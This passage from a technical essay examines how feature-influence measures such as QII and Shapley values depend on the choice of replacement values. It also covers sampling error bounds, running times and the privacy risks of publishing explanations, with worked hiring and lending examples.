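A fixed reference suits a comparison with a particular person or an agreed default. But if a person already has the reference's value for an attribute, replacing that attribute alone changes nothing, so it has no influence. If the reference were a woman, gender would have zero influence for every woman under rule 2. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) describe using a fixed reference as efficient but highly sensitive to which reference is used.

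In *The Explanation Game*, which predates the 2025 paper of the same name, Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly recommend choosing the comparison group deliberately. In one of their examples, a model built from the records of the lender Lending Club predicts whether borrowers will default. It gave a high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, too high for a lender that accepts 15% of applications. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, recently opened accounts added 0.10 to the risk, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio added nothing. When the applicant was compared with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, recently opened accounts added 0.11 and the other three factors added 0.02 or 0.03 each. Merrick and Taly argue that the first comparison would have misled the applicant into dismissing those three factors. However, the three contributions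 are small even in the second comparison, and recently opened accounts contribute the most in both.

Drawing replacement values uniformly makes rare values as likely as common ones. Merrick and Taly explained an income model's low score for a person who, like over 90% of people in the data, had no capital gains. The lack of gains lowered the score by 0.03 when replacement values came from the population, but by 0.79 when they were drawn uniformly, because almost every value in the range of possible gains is above zero. The average score also rose from 0.24 to 0.82. The uniform result shows that large gains strongly affect the model's score, but it does little to explain why this person scored below other people.

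Whichever of these distributions the analyst uses, the result is an average of comparisons with individual people. Merrick and Taly prove this for Shapley values. Under rule 2, for example, the woman who cannot lift has a Shapley value of −0.15 for gender. The value is −0.50 when she is compared with a man who can lift and zero when she is compared with anyone else. Since 30% of the applicants are men who can lift, the average is 0.30 × −0.50 = −0.15.

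Such an average can hide large effects in opposite directions. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day added only 3 rentals on average to a prediction of 210. Yet in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour had a larger effect than any other attribute.

The remaining choice, conditional replacement, draws values from people who match the person on the other attributes. Rule 1 uses only lifting ability, but conditional replacement gives lifting ability no influence on women's hiring under this rule, because each woman receives another woman's lifting ability. Conditional replacement measures what an attribute adds to the information in the others. Sarpong and Commey note that it gives the same result as replacement from the population only when the attributes are independent.

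### Credit for an attribute the model ignores

Merrick and Taly show how the choice of replacement values matters with a variation on the moving company example. Of every 100 applicants, 50 are men who can lift, 40 are men who cannot, and 10 are women, none of whom can lift. One model hires every man, and the other hires only men who can lift. Both models hire a man who can lift, and Merrick and Taly list the Shapley values that four methods give for this decision.

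| Source of the new values | Method, as they label it | Hires men: gender | Hires men: lifting | Hires men who can lift: gender | Hires men who can lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional on the other attribute | SHAP | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Population, drawn together | KernelSHAP | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Population, drawn separately | QII | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
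| Uniform | IME | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Conditional values give lifting ability half of the credit in a model that uses only gender. Suppose the analyst first replaces the man's gender with that of a random applicant who can lift. All such applicants are men, so nothing changes. She then replaces his lifting ability as well, which gives him the record of a random applicant and a 90% chance of a job. In this order, lifting ability gets 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 and gender gets nothing. In the reverse order, gender gets 0.10 and lifting ability gets nothing, so each averages 0.05. Merrick and Taly point out that this hides the model's reliance on gender alone.

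Conditional values can also give credit to an attribute that the model ignores. Rule 1 ignores gender, but for a man who can lift, conditional values give gender a Shapley value of +0.10. If the analyst replaces his lifting ability with that of another man, he has a 60% chance of a job, and if she replaces both attributes, he has a 40% chance. Gender therefore gets 0.20 when it is replaced after lifting ability and nothing when it is replaced first. An auditor could wrongly conclude from the average that the rule uses gender. An attribute that a model ignores has no influence when replaced alone, whatever the source of the new values. Gender gets credit here only because removing it changes the values that the analyst draws for lifting ability.

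In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in real data on 25,535 people from an American health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional values gave some credit to body mass index, even though it was not an input to the model. The researchers suggest that this could help detect reliance on a sensitive attribute that the developer has left out. Such credit would show only that the attribute is associated with inputs the model uses, so effects that pass through proxies need a separate test.

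Merrick and Taly also object that only the uniform distribution gives equal credit to the two requirements in the model that hires men who can lift, even though the model treats them alike. Janzing and colleagues answer a similar objection about a different example by arguing that a value further from the average should get more credit for an unusual result. In the hiring example, 90% of applicants are men but only 50% can lift, so the man's strength distinguishes him more from a random applicant than his gender does.

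### Joint and separate draws

Datta and colleagues' 2016 paper takes all the new values for a set of attributes from one person. The definition of set influence and the formula for estimating it are both explicit about this. Merrick and Taly say instead that QII draws each attribute in the set separately from its own distribution, so the figures they list for QII do not come from the method as the 2016 paper defines it. The confusion may come from a sentence in that paper that describes the new values as "drawn independently from the priors of the given input".

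The difference appears only when the analyst replaces both attributes. If she replaces the man's gender alone, he stays a man with probability 0.90, so the influence is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. If she replaces lifting ability alone, the influence is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The table gives the rest of the calculation for the model that hires men who can lift.

| | Drawn together | Drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
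| Chance of a job with both replaced | 0.50 | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 |
| Joint influence | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 |
| Gender after lifting ability | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 |
| Lifting ability after gender | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 |
| **Shapley value, gender** | (0.10 + 0) / 2 = **0.05** | (0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = **0.075** |
| **Shapley value, lifting ability** | (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = **0.45** | (0.50 + 0.45) / 2 = **0.475** |

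The correct values for QII are therefore 0.05 and 0.45, the same as for KernelSHAP. The terminology makes the mistake easy to repeat. Merrick and Taly call separate draws "joint-marginal", as do Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who call the joint draw "marginal".

The distinction also matters on real data. In Merrick and Taly's income model, switching from joint to separate draws changed the contribution of marital status from −0.10 to −0.08 and that of relationship from −0.04 to −0.02. The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.19.

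### Records unlike any real person

Joint draws keep the new values consistent with one another but not with the rest of the record. Hooker and Mentch make this their main objection to shuffling in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019, later revised with Zhou). Shuffling one of two closely correlated attributes produces many combinations that are rare or absent in the data. A model has had little or no training on such records, so its output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

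Hooker and Mentch tested shuffling on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten attributes plus a little noise. The first five attributes had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When the first two attributes had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to depend more on those two than on the third, fourth and fifth, and often more than on the ninth. Linear regression kept the correct order. They conclude that the problem requires both correlated attributes and a flexible model.

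A simpler simulation shows the cause. Two attributes again had a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome depended only on the first. A random forest's predictions followed the first attribute where there were training data, but they changed with both attributes when one was high and the other low, a combination with almost no training examples. Shuffling the second attribute created many records with this combination, so that attribute appeared important although it had no effect on the outcome.

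This result is less damaging for an audit than it first appears. The forest's predictions did change with the second attribute on those records, so the measurement described the forest correctly, though not the outcome it was trained to predict. An auditor should worry about whether any applicant will ever have that combination of values, since the classifier's response to it otherwise affects nobody.

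Extrapolation can produce absurd figures when a model's output has no limits. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues trained a linear model with interactions between attributes on 506 records of Boston house values, which averaged 22.5. For a house worth 8.8, the model predicted 6.0, but SHAP gave the tax attribute a value of 448, and the model predicted about −1,000 for one altered record. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. A yes-or-no classifier cannot produce such extreme outputs, but extrapolation can still reverse its decisions.

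Borgonovo and colleagues recommend using only replacement values that fit the rest of the record. They first convert every attribute to a common bell-shaped scale. Then they predict the attribute being replaced from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. This reduced the measured importance of one housing attribute from about 220 to 0.72.

The restriction has a drawback, which appears in Borgonovo and colleagues' own benchmark. For the ten-attribute simulation, they calculated the importance that each attribute should have under restricted replacement. When the correlation between the first two attributes rose from 0 to 0.9, their importance fell from 0.167 to 0.033, although their weights in the formula stayed the same. The third attribute, with an equal weight, had an importance of 0.176. The researchers intend this, because they want to measure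 the information that only one attribute carries. But it could badly mislead an auditor. If every man could lift and no woman could, conditional replacement would always return a person's own gender, and a rule that hired only men would show no influence of gender.

### Replies to the objection

Janzing and colleagues argue that drawing replacement values from the population is the correct way to intervene on a program's inputs, not just a convenient approximation to conditional values. They reason that an analyst can set some inputs to a person's values without affecting the others, which therefore keep their usual joint distribution. Conditional values would change those other inputs too, as if entering "man" in a form also altered the entry for lifting ability. In their example with two inputs that always agree, conditional values assign a Shapley value of 0.25 or −0.25 to an input the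 program ignores. They say the 2016 QII paper contains all of these ideas, at least implicitly.

The program does give those outputs for those records, however unlikely the records are, so the measurement is not false, though it may be irrelevant.

Chen and colleagues say that neither population draws nor conditional values are right in general, because an explanation can be true to the model or true to the data. To test truth to the model, they used a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's attributes by Shapley value and set them to the population average one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from population draws than when it came from conditional values. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the Shapley value from population draws is the attribute's weight multiplied by its distance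 from the average. That is exactly how much the score changes when the attribute is set to the average.

To study truth to the data, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than population draws did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. This is useful to a biologist, who cares about the disease rather than one particular model. Switching to a linear model that spreads weight among correlated genes also made the ranking from population draws more accurate. That model took seconds to train, while preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

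An audit examines what a particular classifier does with its inputs, so by this reasoning it should draw replacement values from the population. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) likewise reserves conditional values for determining which attributes carry information about a prediction, and notes that recent releases of widely used tools draw from the population by default.

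It is harder to say which choice helps people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested explanations based on eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version made people's decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations consistently made people more confident.

### Training the model on improbable records

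*Supervising Feature Influence* tries to address the problem of improbable records by correcting the model rather than the measurement. Its example is a lender whose younger applicants have low incomes and whose older ones have high incomes. Models that use only age, only income or both can make nearly the same predictions for real applicants. Ordinary training gives no basis for choosing among them, yet the influence of age is very different in each.

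The paper proves a general version of this. Let an attribute's influence be the average chance that replacing it changes the decision. Suppose that a certain kind of record is almost absent from the data, but replacing the attribute turns a share γ of all records from ordinary ones into that kind. Then for any model, there is another that agrees with it on almost all real people and in which the attribute's influence is at least γ/2. If γ is 0.5, even a model that ignores the attribute agrees on almost all real people with a model in which the attribute's influence is at least 0.25.

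The proposed remedy is to train the model on some of the altered records. An auditor or domain expert picks an attribute whose influence looks suspicious, the developer generates a batch of records with that attribute replaced, and someone labels them with the decisions they should receive. The developer adds the labelled records to the training data, retrains the model and repeats these steps. In tests, a second model trained on fuller data supplied the labels. The attributes' influences on the retrained models moved closer to their influences on the labelling model, and accuracy on ordinary records did not fall.

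This lets a developer decide how the model should behave on unusual records instead of leaving it to chance. An outside auditor who can only query a finished classifier cannot use it. It also requires someone to know the right decision for each altered record, which is feasible for a young person with a high income but not for a pregnant man.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that changes the measurement. It keeps the random replacement but counts only the altered records that fall within a region of plausible ones. The analyst must define that region, often with a second model. *RelShap* (2026), which compares the approaches, warns that the explanations may then depend on that model's quality.

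### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England tested how much correlation between attributes disrupts four popular methods: SHAP, permutation importance, LIME and partial dependence plots (which show how a model's average prediction changes with one attribute). They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 attributes, whose outcome was a weighted sum of the attributes plus noise. The attributes were independent in one version and correlated in the other, though mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

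They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each version, and repeated the experiment 500 times. They then compared each method's ranking of the attributes with the ranking by true weight, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. With independent attributes, the correlations were close to 1. With correlated attributes, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations. In many runs, one of the three most important attributes dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

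This is a serious warning for anyone who uses such rankings to learn what drives an outcome in the world. It is weaker evidence about audits, because Cickovic and Serafino judged the rankings against the process that generated the data, not against what each fitted model used. A random forest might rely on an attribute that has no true weight but is correlated with one that has a large weight. A method that ranked this attribute highly would be right about the forest but would score worse in the test. The simulation cannot distinguish this case from one in which the method measured the model incorrectly. It also did not include QII, although SHAP and permutation importance use similar replacements.

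Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated attributes and reporting results for each group, which is how set influence works. They consider conditional versions of SHAP largely impractical because these require estimating how all the attributes vary together. This is becoming easier. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, estimated conditional values with TabPFN, a model pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets, without training a new model for every set of attributes. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their tests and only slightly worse in the rest, and it ran in a fraction of the time. They tested only datasets with few enough attributes to evaluate every set, so the results do not yet cover a model with 50 inputs.

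### Checking for implausible combinations

The simplest check is to count the altered records that could not describe a real person, such as an unmarried husband. The analyst can write rules that detect these contradictions in the altered dataset. She can also compare how often each pair of values occurs before and after the replacement. In Merrick and Taly's example, women who can lift go from 0% of the records to 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. In the main example, women who can lift go from 10% to 20% of the 100 records, but ten of the real applicants already have this combination, so no record has a new one.

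The count also limits how much error the implausible records can cause. If they make up 5% of the altered records, they can shift the overall hiring rate after the replacement by at most 5 percentage points, however the classifier treats them. For the women's hiring rate, the relevant share is that among the women's altered records. If that share is also 5%, implausible records could account for all of an influence of −0.03 but not for all of one of −0.20.

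With many attributes, no list of rules will catch every odd combination, so an analyst can train a second classifier to tell real records from altered ones. If this classifier does no better than guessing, the replacement has probably not created many unusual records. If it succeeds easily, the records it most confidently identifies as altered are the ones to inspect, starting with those where the replacement changed the original classifier's decision.

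Borgonovo and colleagues compare the distribution of the model's predictions before and after shuffling. In the housing data, shuffling one attribute produced a long tail of predictions far outside the usual range, and restricting the replacement values removed most of it. For a yes-or-no classifier, this check requires the underlying score, which the company may not disclose. Scores that stay in the usual range are only weak evidence that the replacement values are realistic, because a classifier can give an ordinary score to a combination of attributes that no real person could have.

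If the checks find a problem, the analyst can replace closely related attributes together. She can also repeat the measurement with values drawn from people who are similar in other respects. If gender has a large influence when values come from the whole population but almost none when they come from similar people, the classifier may be responding to gender only in unusual records, or the other attributes may predict gender so well that its value rarely changes. To tell these apart, she can count how often drawing from similar people changed the gender value, then look at the decisions in those cases alone.

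## Sampling error, running time and privacy

An influence measured with random draws is an estimate, and a second run gives a slightly different number. Datta and colleagues limit the error with a result from probability theory, Hoeffding's bound. Suppose the analyst makes *n* independent draws, each of which gives a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "hired" and 0 for "rejected". The probability that their average misses the true value by ε or more is at most

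2 × exp(−2nε²)

To keep this probability to δ or less, she needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error below 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires 18,445 draws. Halving the error requires about four times as many, 73,778. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a lender with ten million records needs no more draws than one with 30,000.

Datta and colleagues used 37,000 draws for the same target. The performance section of their paper gives the bound as 2 × exp(−nε²), omitting the factor of 2 in the exponent, which doubles the number of draws required. By the correct formula, 37,000 draws leave at most a 0.12% chance that an outcome rate is off by 0.01 or more.

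Even 18,445 draws is a conservative figure, because the bound has to hold in the least favourable case. The usual normal approximation gives about 9,600 draws for an outcome rate near 50% and about 750 for a rate near 2%.

### Differences and small groups

If the analyst runs the classifier on every original record, the rate before the replacement is exact for that dataset, and only the rate after it has sampling error. If she estimates both rates from separate samples, their errors can add up in the difference. To be 95% sure that the difference is within 0.01, she could require each rate to be within 0.005 with 97.5% confidence, which takes 87,641 draws per rate.

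It is better to use the same records for both rates and subtract decision by decision. Each difference is then −1, 0 or 1. This range is twice as wide as before, and the number of draws grows with the square of the range, so Hoeffding's bound asks for 73,778 pairs. (Datta and colleagues print a version of the bound that divides by the range instead of its square. With a range of 2 it gives exactly their 2 × exp(−nε²), which may be where the 37,000 came from.)

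Pairing can help much more than this. For gender under rule 1, which hires everyone who can lift, every paired difference is 0, so the estimate is exact after any number of draws. With two separate samples of 1,000 women, the difference between the hiring rates would have a standard deviation of 0.018, so the analyst could easily report an influence of 0.02 for an attribute the rule ignores.

Sampling from the whole dataset gives less precise estimates for small groups. In the census income data, 271 of the 32,561 people belong to the race category "Other". Only about 308 of 37,000 draws from the whole dataset would be from this group, so the 95% error for its outcome rate would be 0.077 instead of 0.01. Collecting 18,445 draws for the group this way would take about 2.2 million draws in total. The analyst can avoid this by drawing people directly from the group, while still taking replacement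 values from everyone.

More draws reduce only the error in the estimate for this dataset. If the 271 people are a sample from a larger population, the bound still allows an error of about 0.08 in that population's rate. For 50 women, as in the hiring example, it allows an error of 0.19, almost as large as the influence of −0.20 that lifting ability has on their hiring rate. An auditor who publishes a margin of error should say whether it applies to the dataset or to the larger population.

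### Estimating Shapley values

Because the Shapley value is an average over all orders of replacement, a random sample of orders is enough to estimate it. For one person, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the attributes and a random record U from the dataset.
2. Start with the person's real record and note the decision.
3. Go through the attributes in that order, copying U's value into the record each time and running the classifier again.
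4. Credit each attribute with the decision before its replacement minus the decision after it.
5. Repeat with new orders and new records, then average each attribute's credits.

Rule 2 hires only men who can lift, so it rejects the woman who can lift. If gender comes first in the order and U is a man who cannot lift, copying his gender gets her hired, so gender's credit is 0 − 1 = −1. Then copying his lifting ability gets her rejected again, so lifting ability's credit is 1 − 0 = +1. Over many repetitions, the average credits approach her Shapley values, −0.40 for gender and +0.10 for lifting ability. To estimate the values for a group's outcome rate, the analyst also draws a new member of the group each time.

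By Hoeffding's bound, estimating one attribute's average credit to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 73,778 repetitions, since each credit is −1, 0 or 1. Estimating all 13 inputs of the income classifier to that accuracy at once, with the same confidence, takes 125,077 repetitions per input, or about 1.6 million calls to the classifier. Trying every set of attributes with every replacement record would take 267 million calls.

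### Confidence intervals

An interval based on how much the credits vary is usually much narrower than one based on Hoeffding's bound. The analyst computes the standard deviation *s* of an attribute's credits over *m* repetitions, and the 95% confidence interval is approximately the average ± 1.96 × s/√m. After 1,000 repetitions, the intervals for the woman who can lift would be about −0.40 ± 0.03 for gender and +0.10 ± 0.02 for lifting ability. Narrowing gender's interval to ± 0.01 would take about 9,200 repetitions, an eighth of what Hoeffding's bound requires.

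In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly criticise earlier methods for using small samples of replacement records without stating the resulting uncertainty. A Shapley value is an average of comparisons with individual records, so they compute a confidence interval for it from the spread of those comparisons.

KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, evaluates random sets of attributes and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. It originally came with no error estimate and no guidance on how many sets to evaluate. Covert and Lee showed how to estimate its variance while it runs, so an analyst can stop once the confidence intervals are narrow enough. They also found that it converges faster if each random set is evaluated along with its complement, the set of all the other attributes.

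Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, build on a property that helps to explain this, which is that Shapley values depend only on the differences between each set's value and its complement's. With two attributes, and v(S) for the influence of replacing the set *S*, the formula is

Shapley value of gender = ½ × [v(gender) − v(lifting ability) + v(both) − v(neither)]

For women's hiring under rule 2, this gives ½ × (−0.10 − 0 − 0.30 − 0) = −0.20, the same value as averaging over the two orders gives.

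Another possible improvement is to evaluate each set at most once. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) modifies KernelSHAP to do this, but the modified version performed only about as well as an existing version that allows repeats.

### Stability of a ranking

Many reports list only the top few attributes, and readers may care more about their order than the numbers. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) show that repeating a calculation on the census income data can change which five attributes rank highest. They provide two tests for a finished ranking.

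One test checks the ranking from the top down. It compares the first attribute with all the others, adjusting for the fact that the analyst picked it because it ranked first. If the evidence is strong enough, the test moves on to the second attribute, and it stops at the first failure. The result is a statement such as "the first three places are correct with 90% confidence". The other test checks whether the top five attributes, or any other number chosen beforehand, belong in the top group, regardless of their order.

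Drawing samples until a test succeeds produces too many false confirmations, because every test is another chance to be wrong. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives: a test designed for repeated use as data accumulate, and a procedure that calculates how many more samples are needed to separate two attributes with similar influence. Their theory assumes that the attributes' errors are independent, which is not the case when the same random orders are used for every attribute. However, in their experiments with KernelSHAP, which also reuses samples, the tests remained valid and slightly conservative.

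More sampling cannot rank attributes whose influence is equal. For the woman who cannot lift, gender and lifting ability both have a Shapley value of −0.15 under rule 2, so the report should present them as tied.

*The Attribution Impossibility* measures how often retraining changes the ranking of attributes. The researchers trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds and compared their rankings on the same test records. The order was unstable for 23% of attribute pairs, and for 37% when the test records also varied. Better sampling cannot remove the instability that comes from training, so a confidence interval applies only to the version of the classifier that the auditor queried.

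### Running times

Datta and colleagues timed their 2016 prototype on the income data, using 37,000 samples and a computer with an Intel i7 processor and 4 GB of memory. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Measurement | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Decision forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the group gap | 0.56 | 234.93 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Average chance that a decision changes | 0.85 | 322.82 | 0.77 | 1.12 |
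| Shapley values for one person | 6.85 | 2,522.3 | 7.78 | 9.30 |
| Banzhaf indices for one person | 6.77 | 2,413.3 | 7.64 | 10.34 |

Calculating one person's Shapley values took seven seconds with logistic regression and 42 minutes with the support vector machine, which computes many distances for every decision. The classifier's speed affected the running time far more than the choice between the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index.

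This is still true, and most recent research aims to reduce the number of evaluations. The number of sets doubles with every added attribute, but according to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), the number an estimator has to evaluate grows much more slowly in theory. With *d* attributes, a number proportional to d × (log d)⁴ is enough for KernelSHAP, and one proportional to d × (log d)² is enough for LeverageSHAP, a newer version that favours the sets with the most weight in the regression.

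Most estimators choose their sets without using earlier results. *ShaplEIG* (2026) introduced a method that uses those results to predict the values of untried sets, then evaluates the set likely to be most informative. It needs fewer evaluations, but choosing the sets can itself take hours or days. In November 2026, Rundel and colleagues reduced this extra time by a factor of up to 1,634. Their version is more accurate than the best non-adaptive estimators in the same total time if each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. In QII, evaluating a set means averaging over many replacement records, so one evaluation may require hundreds of calls to the classifier. For a fast classifier such as logistic regression, simple random orders remain a reasonable choice.

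Calls can also cost money. *ShaplEIG* gives the example of large models with a fee for each query. At one cent per call, 18,445 draws would cost about $184, and the 1.6 million calls for a full set of Shapley values would cost over $16,000.

### Differential privacy

Influence figures are computed from real people's records, so publishing them can reveal something about those people. Suppose the moving company publishes the women's hiring rate under rule 1, which is 10 out of 50, or 20%. One woman then withdraws, and the company publishes the new rate. Anyone who knows she withdrew can tell that the classifier had approved her if the new rate is 18.4% (9 out of 49), or rejected her if it is 20.4% (10 out of 49).

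Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to each published figure. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and for any set of possible results,

P(result in the set, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in the set, second dataset)

Here ε measures the loss of privacy, not an estimate's error. If ε is 0.1, no result is more than 1.11 times as likely with one dataset as with the other. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.72 times. Someone who knew every other record and thought the classifier equally likely to have approved or rejected the woman could then become at most 73% sure of either decision.

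The amount of noise depends on the figure's sensitivity, which is the most the figure can change when one record changes. Datta and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, equals the sensitivity divided by ε. Changing one record moves the peak of the noisy figure's distribution by at most the sensitivity, so the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The chance that the noise is larger than *t* in either direction is exp(−t/scale).

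The table gives the sensitivities that Datta and colleagues derive for a dataset of *N* people, and the resulting noise for the 32,561 people in the income data when ε is 1.

| Influence on | Sensitivity | Noise scale, income data |
|---|---|---|
| One person's decision | 1/N | 0.00003 |
| The average chance that a decision changes | 2/N | 0.00006 |
| A group's outcome rate | 2/(size of the group) | 0.00019 for women |
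| The gap between two groups | 2/(size of the smaller group) | 0.00019 for women and men |

For one person's decision, the analyst averages over *N* replacement values, and changing one record changes at most one of them. For the average over everyone, a record appears both as a person and as a source of replacement values, so it is in 2*N* − 1 of the *N*² pairs, or less than 2/*N* of the total. Datta and colleagues leave out the second role when they derive the sensitivity for groups, so the last two rows should be slightly higher. The sensitivity of a Shapley value is at most twice that of the influence it divides.

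The noise added for privacy is tiny compared with the accepted sampling error of 0.01, so a single figure about a large group loses almost no accuracy.

They add that sampling increases privacy further. If a procedure has an ε of 1 and the analyst runs it on a random tenth of the records, its ε for the full dataset is at most 0.2. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the smaller sample needs ten times as much noise. Sampling also could not increase privacy in their own experiment, which made more draws than there were records.

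### Noise in small groups

The noise becomes a problem when a group is small. Datta and colleagues treat the influence on a gap as useless if the noise exceeds 0.005, and they calculate how often this would happen in the income data with an ε of 1. Their stated noise scale is 2/n, where *n* here is the number of people in the smaller group, so the probability should be exp(−0.0025n). Most of the probabilities they published are far lower than this formula gives.

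| Groups compared | Smaller group | Noise scale | Chance from the stated scale | Published chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 10,771 | 0.0002 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| White people and everyone else | 4,745 | 0.0004 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Black people and everyone else | 3,124 | 0.0006 | 0.04% | below 0.001% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander people and everyone else | 1,039 | 0.0019 | 7% | 0.006% |
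| American Indian or Eskimo people and everyone else | 311 | 0.0064 | 46% | 8% |
| "Other" race and everyone else | 271 | 0.0074 | 51% | 13% |

The published figures match the formula 2 × exp(−0.01n), except in the row for white people. This formula would follow from a noise scale of 1/(2n), a quarter of the stated one, and an unnecessary doubling of the probability. With the stated scale, a group needs about 1,200 people to keep the chance below 5%.

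The threshold of 0.005 is strict, though. For the group of 271, the noise stays below 0.022 in 95% of reports, which is low enough to detect an influence of 0.09, like that of marital status on the gap between the sexes, but not one of 0.02.

Publishing several figures makes the problem much worse, because under the simplest rule their values of ε add up. If a report on all 13 inputs has a total ε of 1, each input gets an ε of only 1/13. For the group of 271, the noise scale then rises from 0.0074 to 0.096, which is larger than any influence that Datta and colleagues found on the gap between the sexes.

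Personal reports use up the privacy budget fastest. If 10,000 people each receive 13 Shapley values and the total ε is still 1, the noise scale is about 8, although the values lie between −1 and 1. Under a tighter rule, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, but the noise would still be substantial. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) describes the result of repeated queries to QII as "unacceptable cumulative information leakage".

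The noise does not protect the person a report describes. Under rule 2, each of the four kinds of applicant has a different pair of Shapley values, so anyone who knows the rule and sees −0.40 for gender and +0.10 for lifting ability can tell that the applicant is a woman who can lift. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that used Shapley values from commercial machine-learning services to recover people's private inputs. A company should therefore protect a personal report as carefully as the record it was computed from.

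### Leaks from the training data

People in the classifier's training data may also be at risk. Patel and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper protects only the records used to measure influence and does not analyse the training data.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations reveal that a particular person's record was used in training. That fact can itself be sensitive, for example if all the records came from patients with one disease. Half of the records in each test had been used in training, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

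The main attack used gradient explanations, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each attribute. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so the output changes little around them and the scores in their explanations are small and similar. The attacker guesses that a record was used in training if the variance of its scores is below a threshold.

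| Type of explanation | Methods tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Based on gradients or similar calculations inside the model | Gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation | Better than guessing on shopping data and Texas hospital records, but not on census income data or records of diabetic patients |
| Based on altered inputs | SmoothGrad, LIME | No better than guessing |
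| Based on examples | Showing the training records with the most influence on a decision | Revealed training records directly, and in some cases almost the whole dataset |

The attacks worked where the models had memorised their training data. Models trained on the Texas records, which have 6,170 attributes, were 98% accurate on the training records and 52% accurate on new ones. Models trained on the census income data were 85% accurate on both. The example-based explanations put minorities at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

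Shokri and colleagues did not attack QII, but it belongs with the methods based on altered inputs, which they conjecture are safe from this attack. Their evidence is limited. LIME was slow to compute, so they attacked it only on small models, each trained on 1,000 records. They also do not regard the resistance as a strength. They think it may arise because these methods query the model on unrealistic records, where its behaviour reveals little about what it learned. They argue that an explanation of a model that has memorised its training data should reflect the memorisation.

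Later attacks have been stronger. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on models that classify images. With default settings, the methods leaked up to 74.9% more information about who was in the training data than earlier work had reported. Adding noise, capping extreme scores and hiding some of them reduced the leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while reducing the explanations' usefulness by less than 3.3% on average. These percentages may not carry over to QII, because image models differ a great deal from a hiring classifier with a few attributes, but the results do show that one failed attack is poor evidence that a method is safe.

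### Private explanations

Patel and colleagues designed a differentially private method for explaining a classifier's individual decisions. Like LIME, it fits a simple linear model to the classifier's decisions on similar records. It fits the model in small steps and adds random noise to each step. They use a looser form of differential privacy, which allows a small extra probability, δ, on top of the factor e^ε.

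The method saves privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations. If a new person closely resembles someone whose decision it has already explained, it gives the same explanation and uses no more of the budget. Otherwise it starts from the most suitable earlier explanation, so it needs fewer steps. In tests, most of the budget use came in roughly the first 100 queries. Once the budget has run out, the method can still build new explanations entirely from old ones, but they are less accurate. Explaining decisions about people with unusual records uses up the budget faster because they lie in sparse parts of the data.

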